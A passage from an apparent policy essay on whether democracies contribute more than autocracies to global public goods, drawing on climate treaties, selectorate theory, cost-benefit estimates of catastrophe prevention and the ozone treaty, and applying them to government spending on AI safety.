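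Neither experiment compares democracy with autocracy. In Munich, the players without delegates were individuals acting alone, and Kocher and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which randomly chosen delegates also raised contributions. Some of the rise from 9.6% to 48.3% may therefore come from having one person decide for a group, whether or not the group elected her. The sample is also small, with only eight societies that had delegates.

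### Ratification and elections

A democratic leader may need her legislature to ratify an agreement she has negotiated. In Harstad's account, a reluctant legislature can help her in the negotiations, because she can credibly tell the other side that it will not approve a larger contribution. If legislatures on both sides are too reluctant, there may be no agreement that both will ratify, even though both negotiators want one.

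Parties may also reject a policy because it would be hard to repeal. Suppose two parties must both agree to any change, and a policy costs one party 30 a year and the other 70. Each would get a benefit of 75 this year, so both would gain from having the policy now. Next year's benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If it falls between 30 and 70, the second party will want to repeal the policy and the first will refuse. There is a 40% chance of this, and the second party would lose 20 on average, so its expected loss is 8. This is more than the 5 it would gain this year, so it blocks the policy. A party might oppose a temporary limit on AI development for the same reason, even if it thought the limit was justified at the time.

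The same obstacle can make a democracy's promises more reliable. Once a country has joined a treaty, the party keenest on it can block an attempt to abandon it, which gives other countries more reason to trust the commitment. Harstad suggests this may help explain why democracies find it worthwhile to negotiate more treaties than autocracies do.

Regular changes of government also affect how leaders see the costs. Suppose a governing party gets twice as much out of public money in office as in opposition, and has an even chance of being in office next term. Giving up a dollar next term then costs it three-quarters as much as giving up a dollar now. So every government would like its successors to contribute more than it is willing to itself. A treaty that starts later can bind those successors, so it may appeal more to an elected leader than to a dictator who expects to stay in power.

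Leaders may also design treaties to win elections. A strong treaty that every party would honour gives voters no reason to prefer the party that signed it. If the governing party and most voters want to comply, the party can gain an electoral advantage by signing a weaker treaty that its opponents would break. Harstad shows that a party opposed to the treaty's aims can also benefit by signing one so weak that most voters would rather break it than comply.

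Some of the research he reviews suggests that elections affect the timing and type of international commitments. Kleine and Minaudier found that governments were less likely to conclude an international agreement when national elections were approaching. Schulze studied climate policy in 20 democracies between 2009 and 2016 and found more subsidies, research grants and public information as elections drew near. A leader who wanted to act on AI safety before an election might likewise find it easier to fund research than to accept pacing, whose costs companies and investors would notice immediately.

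### Free-riding or conflict at home

Domestic politics can reduce a country's contribution even if nobody is free-riding. In Harstad's model of lobbying, a government gives extra weight to people who are organised enough to offer it support in return for policy. If everyone who would bear the cost of a global good is organised in this way and none of the beneficiaries are, the government values the good at half its worth. Harstad thinks such an imbalance is likely in climate policy, because the costs fall on a few large energy companies while everybody shares the benefits.

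In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) argue that domestic conflict over who gains and who loses explains climate politics better than free-riding does. If free-riding were the main obstacle, they reasoned, governments would match each other's efforts and do little until a treaty prevented others from free-riding. They reviewed quantitative data, archival records and interviews with political elites, and found little support for either prediction.

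An example shows how such a conflict could block a safety good. Suppose a rule on AI would be worth 10 dollars to each of 149 million supporters of a democratic leader, and would cost another million supporters 500 dollars each. Her supporters would gain a net 990 million dollars. If a loss of 500 dollars changes people's votes but a gain of 10 dollars does not, she may drop the rule anyway. Her decision does not depend on what other countries do. She could solve the problem by taxing the winners less than 4 dollars each to compensate the losers.

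Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that standard models of free-riding make neither of the predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger tested. The models above support this objection. The larger democracy spends 150 million dollars without any treaty. The smaller one would spend less if another country contributed more, and in Harstad's basic model each country ignores what the others do. Countries can therefore act unilaterally and not match each other's contributions even when free-riding is severe, and Kennard and Schnakenberg conclude that the tests provide no evidence about how well the theory explains climate politics.

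This protects the theory from one set of tests but does not provide evidence for it. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintain in their rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, that such evidence is still missing. A theory that fits both action and inaction is hard to refute by looking at whether governments acted. A better test would examine how a country responds when another country's contribution changes for unrelated reasons, or when a domestic industry that opposes the policy declines. The first change should matter more if free-riding is the main obstacle, and the second if domestic conflict is.

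Surveys give some support to Aklin and Mildenberger. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2013) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little enthusiasm for cutting emissions only if other countries did the same. Respondents were more supportive of sanctions on countries that polluted. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. Foreign governments' pledges increased support for climate action only when the pledges were unconditional.

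These answers are hard to reconcile with the Munich experiment, in which voters became less likely to re-elect delegates who gave more than other groups. The students saw exactly what each group had contributed and lost money when their own gave more. Survey respondents lose no money by their answers, and few citizens know what other countries spend on the climate. Voters may tolerate an unequal share as long as nobody draws their attention to it, but a domestic industry that opposes the policy has a strong incentive to point it out. If so, free-riding abroad would be most damaging in countries where those who lose from the policy are well organised.

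Treaties and shared funding address free-riding, while compensating the losers addresses domestic conflict. A treaty can sometimes help with both, because it can protect a government from its own lobbies. In Harstad's model, an organised industry that expects to influence policy later does not invest in making compliance cheaper, since lower costs would only lead the government to demand more of the industry. If a treaty fixes the country's contribution in advance, the industry no longer gains by holding back, so it invests. This gives governments another reason to join, and more than three countries may then find it worthwhile to take part.

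## The case that large coalitions still contribute more

In the model with two democracies and an autocrat, free-riding left the world with far too little of the global good, but a democracy paid for all that was provided and the autocrat paid nothing. Defenders of democracy similarly expect real elected leaders to spend too little and leaders with small coalitions to spend even less.

### Why a leader would pay for something foreigners share

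De Jager's (2022) bachelor's thesis, *The Political Survival of Global Environmental Public Goods*, applies selectorate theory to public goods that cross borders. A leader who cares only about her supporters loses nothing if people abroad benefit too. Published safety research is therefore as useful to her as a domestic programme that costs the same and protects her voters equally well.

A democratic leader could still spend everything on domestic goods, but de Jager gives two reasons why she might not. One is that returns on domestic goods diminish. Suppose she has 100 million supporters, and her first billion dollars of road-building was worth 60 dollars to each of them. Now that most of the useful roads exist, another billion would be worth only 12 dollars each, while a billion spent on safety research would be worth 20. She would fund the research even if it were worthless to the rest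 of the world. An autocrat would still rather give his few supporters cash. A democratic leader whose country still lacked roads would build roads, which suggests that rich democracies should contribute to global goods sooner than poor ones.

This argument assumes that no other country will fund the research first and that the leader can't protect her voters more cheaply with a club good. If either assumption fails, she has less reason to fund the research.

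The other reason is that voters may simply want a global good, such as a stable climate. Bättig and Bernauer consider whether voters in a democracy really want more environmental protection than the elite of an autocracy does. Members of that elite are often richer and better educated than the average voter, which might make them greener. Bättig and Bernauer expect the opposite, for four reasons:

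- Democracies are richer on average, and their richer citizens are more likely to vote.
- Members of an autocratic elite can move away from pollution. Wealthy people in a democracy can do so too, but they have less influence over policy.
- Money spent on the environment could have gone to the elite as private rewards, so each member gives up more than an ordinary voter would.
- People who can do research, travel and publish freely learn more about risks, especially complex ones that are hard to see.

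The last reason applies well to AI, where much of the danger is technical and has not yet happened. If humanity lost control of an AI system, though, an autocrat's supporters would have nowhere to go, so the point about moving away applies poorly. They might then want protection as much as anyone else.

There is some evidence that public demand for environmental protection is higher in democracies. Bättig and Bernauer analysed a survey of about 40 countries and found more concern about climate change in the more democratic ones, even after allowing for income. Greenpeace also had more members per head in democracies. Business groups in a democracy can organise against costly policies, as in Harstad's lobbying model, but campaigners can also organise in favour of them. Some companies even sided with environmental groups in supporting the agreements to protect the ozone layer.

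### Promises and the cost of breaking them

A government that has promised to contribute to a global good may be tempted to break its word. Harstad models this temptation. Take the earlier example of a treaty among four countries, in which each member contributes four units and has a net benefit of 8 a year. A member that cheats for one year contributes a single unit and gets 12.5. If the others find out and stop cooperating, every country gets 3.5 a year from then on. Cheating therefore brings a gain of 4.5 once and, if the others detect it, a loss of 4.5 in every later year. The country keeps its promise if

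q ≥ 1/δ − 1

Here q is the chance that the others detect the cheating, and δ is how much the country values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. If δ is 0.9, an 11% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If δ is 0.6, the chance has to be at least 67%, and if δ is below 0.5, even certain detection isn't enough.

Democracy probably raises q, since journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose a broken promise. Voters may also punish a leader who breaks a public promise, a penalty this model leaves out. The effect on δ is harder to predict. An elected leader may care little about what happens after the next election, but an autocrat who fears a coup may not look any further ahead.

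Harstad concludes that democratisation and global cooperation reinforce each other. Democracies seem more likely than autocracies to join international agreements, and he argues that cooperation in turn helps countries consolidate their democratic institutions. The world could therefore settle into having either many democracies and deep cooperation or few democracies and little cooperation. He thinks it unrealistic to expect autocracies to reform first, so he wants democracies to take the lead. He adds that nobody yet understands well how to start such a shift and keep it going.

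If Harstad is right, each new democracy would add more to global safety than its own contribution, because it would also make cooperation easier for others. The same process could run in reverse when a large democracy stops cooperating.

### Climate promises and climate results

Climate change is a good test of the argument, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Earlier studies of democracy and emissions contradicted one another. In data for 118 countries in 1989, Congleton found that democracies emitted more methane and CFCs per head. Midlarsky found that democracies emitted more carbon dioxide per head in 1990, but Gleditsch and Sverdrup found that they emitted less per head that year. Li and Reuveny found that the result depended on how they measured democracy.

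Bättig and Bernauer suspected that part of the confusion came from mixing up what governments promise with what happens afterwards, so they measured the two separately for 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. Their commitment index has four equal parts. Two cover whether and how quickly a country ratified the 1992 UN climate convention and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The other two cover whether it submitted its latest national climate report, and on time, and how often it paid its dues to the convention's secretariat on time. For results, they used the level and growth of carbon dioxide emissions per head, and an index comparing a country's emissions with the level expected for its income.

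They measured democracy with Freedom House's seven-point scale of political rights, on which China had the lowest score and Canada the highest. They controlled for trade, exposure to climate change, and either past emissions or fossil fuel production, and in most cases for income and economic growth. The table shows the estimated effect of moving from China's level of democracy to Canada's, as a share of each 0-to-1 scale. A plus sign means a larger contribution to the global good.

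| Measure | Effect of democracy |
|---|---|
| Political commitment | +19% |
| Level of emissions per head | +6% |
| Growth of emissions per head | No clear effect |
| Emissions compared with income | About −14% |

The effect on commitment held up when Bättig and Bernauer left out the richest tenth of countries and when they tried six other measures of democracy. The results for emissions are mixed, and they conclude that democracy's effect there is ambiguous. They regard growth in emissions as a fairer test than levels, because their argument is that democracies try harder to improve, whatever their starting point. They also have doubts about the negative result in the last row, since fossil fuel production drives most of that estimate.

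They had expected a weaker effect on emissions than on commitments. A government can decide on its own to ratify a treaty, but emissions also depend on technology, costs and the competence of the agencies that carry out the policy. Politicians may respond to public demand with ambitious promises and neglect the difficulties of keeping them, hoping that voters won't notice in time to punish them. Free-riding and a preference for immediate benefits over later ones add to the problem.

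Cars seem to be part of the explanation. Bättig and Bernauer found no clear effect of democracy on the growth of emissions from electricity and heating, but transport emissions grew faster in more democratic countries. A few large power stations are easier to regulate than millions of vehicles, and elected governments may be reluctant to restrict people's freedom to travel. The transport result is weaker than the one for commitments because it was statistically significant only at the 10% level in the main analysis.

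Bättig and Bernauer also found that rich and democratic countries had the largest gap between words and deeds. But the gap grows with how much a country promises, and a government that promises nothing has no gap. Suppose a democracy scores 0.8 for commitment and an autocracy 0.6, and both score 0.5 for emissions. The democracy's gap is three times as large, although it has done no less for the climate.

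However, the commitments may have required very little. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for industrialised countries, so most of the 185 countries could ratify it without having to cut emissions. China, which ratified it, had a slightly higher commitment score than the United States, which did not (0.65 against 0.63). Germany and the United Kingdom scored 0.85 and 0.95, so scores varied widely among democracies.

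Emissions are a poor measure of effort too. North Korea's emissions per head fell by 4.6% a year between 1990 and 2004, more because its economy collapsed than because its government wanted to protect the climate. Norway's rose by 1.8% a year, although it had one of the highest commitment scores. Countries did not have to start meeting their Kyoto targets until 2008, four years after the data end, so any effect of the treaty on emissions had little time to appear. De Jager argues that emissions change for too many other reasons to show how willing a government is to contribute, and prefers to look at what countries give to international bodies. The UN Environment Programme, for example, gets about 95% of its budget from voluntary contributions. But such payments are small next to the cost of cutting emissions, so they have the same weakness as ratification.

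Bättig and Bernauer expected stronger results from democracies once policies had time to work. Public concern is greater in democracies, which also do more environmental monitoring and research, and emissions had already stopped rising with income in most rich democracies.

### Whether coalition size is the reason

Even if democracies contribute more, the reason may not be the size of their winning coalitions. Democracies also have free newspapers, independent courts and habits of public debate, any of which could lead to better policy. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues claimed in 2003 that coalition size mattered more than all these features. Clarke and Stone showed that the statistical method behind this claim was flawed.

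Coalition size and democracy scores are closely correlated, at about 0.8. If countries that score high on both have healthier citizens, researchers have to work out how much of the difference is due to each. The method used in 2003 credited coalition size with everything the two had in common. Clarke and Stone proved that this gives the same estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out of the analysis. The method treated national income the same way, so it also credited coalition size with some of the benefits of being rich.

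They then repeated 70 of the original results with democracy, income and other factors properly included. In 28 cases coalition size no longer had a statistically significant effect, and in five the effect was significant in the opposite direction. Government spending was one of the five, as larger coalitions were now associated with lower spending. Most of the other effects shrank. The original analysis implied that people in countries with the largest coalitions live nearly 13.5 years longer than people in those with the smallest, and the corrected figure was 2.7 years. The estimated reduction in illiteracy fell from 36 percentage points to 13.

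In an earlier version of the paper, Clarke and Stone gave more detail on health and education, where the theory did best. Seven of ten health measures and three of four education measures still improved significantly with coalition size, though usually by much less than before. They also pointed out that the measure of coalition size is crude, because it adds up four features of a political system, such as whether the government is civilian, and gives every full democracy the top score. So they tried a measure that varies between democracies, the share of the electorate that voted for the governing parties. The results supported the theory in only two of 32 tests and contradicted it in ten. But these data covered 20 democracies, so they are weak evidence of how democracies differ from autocracies.

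The theory's originators, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, replied in the same journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests that didn't use it. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation between countries than other aspects of democracy did.

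The new tests control for "elements of democracy other than W", whereas Clarke and Stone controlled for a broad democracy score that overlaps with coalition size. The choice matters a lot because a broad score may absorb part of the effect of coalition size, while a narrow one may leave other factors' effects attributed to coalition size. No method can fully separate two variables this closely related.

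This dispute casts more doubt on why democracies have better health and literacy than on whether they do. They would still have both if the real cause were free newspapers and public debate. But the cause affects how far the advantage extends across borders. An advantage that comes only from the need to please voters should extend only as far as voters' concerns, while one that comes from open debate and respect for rights might extend further, since foreign scientists and campaigners can take part in the debate too.

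Coalition size may also matter only where the state is capable and the regime is stable. Cao and Ward (2015), in *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, argue that a large coalition gives a leader a reason to supply public goods but not the means. Many public goods need a competent state to plan and carry them out, and a leader who expects the regime to fall soon has no reason to start something that takes years. When Cao and Ward tested this on air pollution, they found little support for the original theory, but democracies with large coalitions, capable states and stable regimes controlled pollution better than autocracies did.

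Their results may also help explain the gap between climate promises and emissions, because ratifying a treaty takes far less government capacity than changing how a country produces its energy. Many safety goods also require a lot of capacity. Testing advanced AI models takes specialist staff and computing power, and some safety research will take years to pay off. A poor or unstable democracy might sign an AI agreement as readily as a rich one but be unable to do much to carry it out.

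### Whether democracies keep their word

Research on military alliances partly supports the idea that democracies are reliable partners. Nieman and Gibler (2023) acknowledge in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* that democracies form more lasting alliances than autocracies and honour their commitments at higher rates.

A country can have a good record of keeping promises without being more willing than others to keep them. Von Stein, in work on human rights treaties that Bättig and Bernauer cite, suggests that democracies keep their promises largely because they make only those they know they can keep. A government that promises 10 units of a global good and delivers all 10 has a perfect record, but one that promises 40 and delivers 25 contributes two and a half times as much. If democracies are careful about what they promise, they may contribute little even though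 other countries can trust them.

Democracies were less cautious in climate policy, where they promised more than autocracies and fell further short of their promises. Bättig and Bernauer contrast this with human rights and monetary policy, where other studies had found that democracies complied better. The difference may partly reflect how compliance is defined, since a government can break a treaty only if the treaty sets a specific obligation, and the climate commitments in their index included few of those.

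Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, question whether lasting alliances show that allies are reliable. An alliance can last for decades because nobody attacks its members, and then no one learns whether they would have fought for one another. The features that make a democracy responsive to its voters may also make it less dependable, because the voters who have to honour a promise may not be the ones who supported making it.

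In their own research, Nieman and Gibler find that alliance reliability depends on a country's strategic situation and its opportunities to back out, rather than on its domestic institutions. They note that after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden pledged to defend every inch of NATO territory, yet Poland raised its military budget by 60% and Latvia brought back conscription. This is weak evidence of distrust, because a country next to a war has good reason to rearm even if it trusts its allies. But it suggests that governments with the most to lose do not rely on a democracy's promise alone.

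American climate policy shows how an election can undo a commitment by changing the party in the White House. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol under President Clinton, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. It joined the Paris Agreement under President Obama, left in 2020 under President Trump, rejoined in 2021 under President Biden and left again in January 2026, after Trump returned to office.

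In Harstad's account of treaties and domestic politics, the party keenest on an agreement can block an attempt to abandon it. Nobody could block a US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, because Obama had joined without asking the Senate to ratify it and his successor could leave without asking either. A Senate vote would have made the commitment harder to reverse, but it would probably have failed. American presidents negotiating an AI agreement would face the same choice between a promise they can make alone, which the next president can withdraw, and a stronger one that the Senate may refuse.

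The United States is only one democracy, and an unusually polarised one. Most others, including all the members of the European Union, have stayed in the Paris Agreement. Counting exits also makes autocracies look better than they are, because a government that faces little scrutiny at home can remain in an agreement and ignore it. For an agreement on pacing, an open exit would be much less dangerous than secret cheating, because other countries would know about it.

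### Whether the edge shrinks abroad

Testing whether the democratic edge is smaller for global goods requires comparing goods that differ in how much of their benefit stays at home. Bättig and Bernauer did not make this comparison, but they considered whether the edge might be smaller. They accept that politicians and voters may care less about global problems than about local ones, but see no reason why this should weaken democracies' efforts more than autocracies'.

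Their argument does not rule out a smaller edge. In the earlier example, a democracy supplied 60 units of a domestic good and an autocracy 20, an edge of 40. If both supply half as much when the benefits go abroad, they supply 30 and 10. The democracy still supplies three times as much as the autocracy, but its edge falls to 20. The edge stays at 40 only if both cut their supply by the same number of units. That is impossible if the democracy cuts more than 20, because the autocracy supplied only 20 to begin with.

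Air pollution and carbon dioxide allow a rough comparison. Both come largely from burning fuel in the same power stations and vehicles, but air pollution does most of its harm nearby, while carbon dioxide affects the whole world. Cao and Ward found that capable and stable democracies controlled air pollution better than autocracies, but Bättig and Bernauer found no consistent democratic advantage in carbon dioxide emissions. One would expect this pattern if the democratic advantage shrinks as a country keeps a smaller share of the benefits.

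But the two goods differ in other ways. Air pollution is visible and makes people ill now, and a factory can often reduce it by fitting a filter. Cutting carbon dioxide usually means using less fuel or switching fuels, and most of the benefit comes decades later. Voters might therefore care less about carbon dioxide even if all the damage happened at home. The two studies also used different methods, and Cao and Ward's result applies only to some democracies.

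The transport figures suggest that the home share of the harm does not fully explain democracies' record on emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm abroad whether it comes from a car or a power station. If democracies fell short only because they discount harm to foreigners, they should have done equally badly in both sectors. But they did worse in transport, where cutting emissions would have imposed visible costs and restrictions on their own voters.

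On AI safety, democracies will probably do more than autocracies when voters have to give up little, as with signing a declaration. Pacing AI development, like restricting car travel, would require voters to give up more, and a democratic leader may find it hard to defend at home even if her voters care a good deal about people abroad.

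## The case that self-interest is enough when catastrophe strikes at home

A democratic leader can protect foreigners without caring about them if the same danger threatens her own voters. An AI catastrophe could well threaten both, because a country that lost control of an AI system would probably be among the victims. A government that cares only about its own citizens may therefore already have reason to spend a lot on prevention.

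### What prevention is worth to Americans

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley quantify this argument in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. They take the method that US agencies use to assess road safety and pollution rules and apply it to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They consider AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

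Most of the risk estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord. For the next hundred years, he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk over the century, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

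The method also needs a price for reducing the risk of death. Economists estimate this price from what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and from how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay 700 dollars to reduce their own risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay 7 million dollars to prevent one death on average. This total is called the value of a statistical life. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used 11.8 million dollars as its main figure, with a range from about 7 million to 16.5 million.

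Shulman and Thornley then choose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research into AI safety and governance. The package would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and the AI work might cost up to $10 billion.

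They assume that the whole package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| American deaths prevented, on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came at once | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
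| Value if it comes after ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Cost, all paid at the start | | Under $400 billion |

These assumptions are cautious, because the calculation uses the lowest value of a life in the department's range and the highest rate at which the White House tells agencies to discount future benefits, 7% a year. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. If the calculation uses that reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit to Americans comes to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

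The result doesn't depend on concern for future generations either. On the cautious assumptions, about 80% of the benefit, or 517 billion dollars, goes to Americans who are already alive. Many other arguments for preventing catastrophes rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on those arguments would require higher taxes and cuts to programmes such as Social Security, and that any government that tried it would lose most of its support. Selectorate theory would also predict that loss of support.

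### Lower risks and weaker measures

The assumption that the package removes 0.1 percentage points of risk has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that differ only in the things we are uncertain about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of these worlds, which sounds modest but which nobody can check.

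The risk estimates are also matters of judgement. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, half Ord's figure. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that researchers' answers in an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in question wording.

The table above omits the total risk because the benefit depends only on how much risk the measures remove. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.062 points. With a life valued at 11.8 million dollars and a 3% discount rate, 0.025 points is enough. But the measures can't remove more risk than there is, so the next table shows what share of the total risk they would have to remove to break even.

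| Risk of catastrophe this decade | Share to remove ($7 million a life, 7% discount) | Share to remove ($11.8 million a life, 3% discount) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85% (based mainly on Ord) | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.185% | 33% | 13% |
| 0.05% | More than all of it | 50% |

The argument therefore still holds if the risk is a few times lower than Ord's estimate. At a tenth of his estimate, the package would have to be very effective to justify its cost, and at a fortieth it would probably be a waste of money. The result also depends on the value placed on life. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, a 0.1-point reduction in risk is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. Many American health researchers use a threshold of $50,000, which would halve the benefit.

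The case for the AI part of the package is much more robust because that part is so cheap. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1% per decade. On the cautious assumptions, spending 10 billion dollars on AI safety pays for itself if it reduces the decade's risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Even if the risk were a hundred times lower than Ord thinks, the spending would only have to remove about 15% of it. As an example of existing spending, Shulman and Thornley welcome a 20-million-dollar programme of research grants, which is 500 times smaller than the 10 billion dollars.

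The evidence for the pandemic measures is firmer than the evidence for the AI measures. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars, so reducing the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth 32 billion dollars a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. No AI disaster on that scale has happened, so there is no similar record to work from.

Pacing AI is harder to justify than research because it could cost far more. Suppose slowing AI down would cost Americans $2 trillion in delayed medicines, products and income. On the cautious assumptions, it would have to reduce the risk by 0.31 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is about 30% of Ord's estimate of the risk from AI for the decade. A leader would need to be fairly confident both that the danger is real and that slowing down would help.

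She might be easier to convince if she expected human-level AI soon. Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. For someone who expects human-level AI within ten years, much of that 20% risk could fall in this decade. Removing even a tenth of a 20% risk would be worth about $13 trillion to Americans.

### Citizens and supporters

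Cost-benefit analysis includes the benefits to every citizen, but selectorate theory assumes that a leader considers only her supporters. On the cautious assumptions, the $400 billion package is worth about $1,960 to each American, which is enough to pass the official test. But a leader with 150 million supporters would reject it if she could divide the money among them instead, because each would get about $2,670. If the package reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points, it would be worth nearly $9,800 to each supporter, and she would fund it.

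An autocrat with 1.5 million supporters could give each of them about $267,000. They would have to value their own lives at around $190 million each to prefer even the more effective package to the money. People given that much would probably pay more for their safety than an average American, but perhaps not that much more. Self-interest therefore seems to favour prevention more strongly in a democracy than in an autocracy, even when the danger threatens everyone.

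The argument also works better in a large country. A democracy with a tenth of America's population and the same incomes would gain about 65 billion dollars from a 0.1-point reduction in the risk, so it would not pay 400 billion dollars for that reduction. Each citizen would be in just as much danger, but fewer people would share the cost.

### What share of the harm falls at home

The effect of a country's size is easier to see with the home share. If h is the home share of a global good, B its benefit to the whole world and C its cost, a country that counts only its own citizens should pay for the good by itself when

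h × B > C

Americans make up a little over 4% of the world's population. If the value of a life were the same everywhere, a measure against global catastrophe would have to bring the world benefits worth about 24 times its cost before the American lives it saved were enough to justify it.

US officials have directly estimated the share of carbon dioxide's damage that falls on the United States. The social cost of carbon is the value of the damage done by one more tonne of emissions, including future harm to health, farming and property. Agencies use it to decide whether a climate rule is worth its cost. In 2010 a group of federal agencies published estimates that counted damage worldwide. In 2017 President Trump disbanded the group, and agencies began counting only damage to the United States.

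The Government Accountability Office's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, compares the two sets of estimates at the same discount rate. The estimated cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 fell from 50 dollars to 7, which implies that 14% of the damage would occur in the United States. A rule that cost 20 dollars for each tonne it prevented would have passed the test before the change and failed it afterwards, even though the climate and economic models were the same. The administration also allowed a higher discount rate, which reduced the estimate further.

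Later research suggests that the damage at home is larger than 7 dollars. In *Economic Damages from Climate Change to U.S. Populations*, Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2025) combined several kinds of evidence and estimated it at 40 dollars or more per tonne emitted in 2030. Another of their methods gave a range of 31 to 85 dollars. The comparable worldwide figure is 230 dollars, from *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*, which lists the estimates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised in 2023.

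| Estimates | Year of emissions | Worldwide damage per tonne | US damage per tonne | Home share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official values before and after 2017 | 2020 | $50 | $7 | 14% |
| Official values before and after 2017 | 2050 | $82 | $11 | 13% |
| EPA (2023); Kopits and colleagues (2025) | 2030 | $230 | About $40 | About 17% |

The home share in the last row is approximate because the two figures come from different methods. The estimate of US damage is about five times the $8 that the first Trump administration used for emissions in 2030. A lower discount rate explains some of the increase. The rest suggests that a government can underestimate its own interest when research on harm at home is incomplete. Research on the harm from AI is much less complete than that on the climate.

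Harm abroad can also affect people at home. Kopits and colleagues list lost trade, migration and political instability, as well as direct harm to Americans who live or own property overseas. They also mention reciprocity. A tonne of carbon cut abroad benefits Americans as much as a tonne cut at home. Suppose it costs 100 dollars to cut a tonne, and each tonne does 40 dollars of damage to Americans. Acting alone, the United States loses 60 dollars. If other countries follow its example and cut two more tonnes, Americans avoid 120 dollars of damage for the same 100 dollars. A government with no concern for foreigners might therefore still use the worldwide figure for damage, and for similar reasons might take precautions with AI that other countries would copy.

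### A value that changes with the president

Almost every recent American president has changed the policy on whether to count damage in other countries. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research group, notes that a federal court rejected the domestic-only approach. The Biden administration then went back to counting worldwide damage, and President Trump ended that practice again in 2025.

The present policy is narrower than the one from Trump's first term. The acting head of the White House regulations office set it out in a May 2025 memo to agencies, Clark (2025), *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. The government no longer keeps a standard estimate of the damage from greenhouse gases. Agencies are to consider emissions only as far as the law requires, and to count only domestic effects unless the law demands more. Even when a court makes them measure emissions,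 they should not put a dollar value on the damage. Clark expected that agencies would have to calculate a dollar value in "few to none" of their decisions.

In the rare cases that remain, the agencies must follow general 2003 rules on cost-benefit analysis. As Hay and Xie (2023) explain, those rules focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents, and require agencies to report effects abroad separately. A draft revision in 2023 would have widened the analysis to include foreigners living abroad.

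The size of the winning coalition can't explain these changes, because it stayed much the same. The parties disagree about how much foreigners should count and about climate change itself. An American valuation of AI risk could swing just as widely.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a global good that self-interest helped to supply. It restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people everywhere from ultraviolet light. The EPA estimated at the time that a freeze on these chemicals followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive then or born by 2075. By the standard methods of the day, those lives were worth about $1.3 trillion. Industry estimated that a freeze would cost the United States about $1 billion. A further 30% cut would have saved another 78,700 American lives, worth $106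 billion.

The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), which introduces declassified records from the Montreal Protocol negotiations, reports that a White House cost-benefit analysis helped settle a dispute within the administration. President Reagan generally favoured deregulation but overruled opponents in his cabinet and backed the treaty. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) concludes that restricting ozone-depleting chemicals would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had joined.

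Barrett classifies the ozone layer and the climate as the same kind of global public good, because both depend on the total effort of all countries. Yet the United States helped lead the ozone treaty and never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* attributes the difference partly to how the United States judged its own interests and partly to how each treaty divided the gains and losses. For ozone, the domestic benefits exceeded the costs by so much that the US share of the global benefits hardly mattered.

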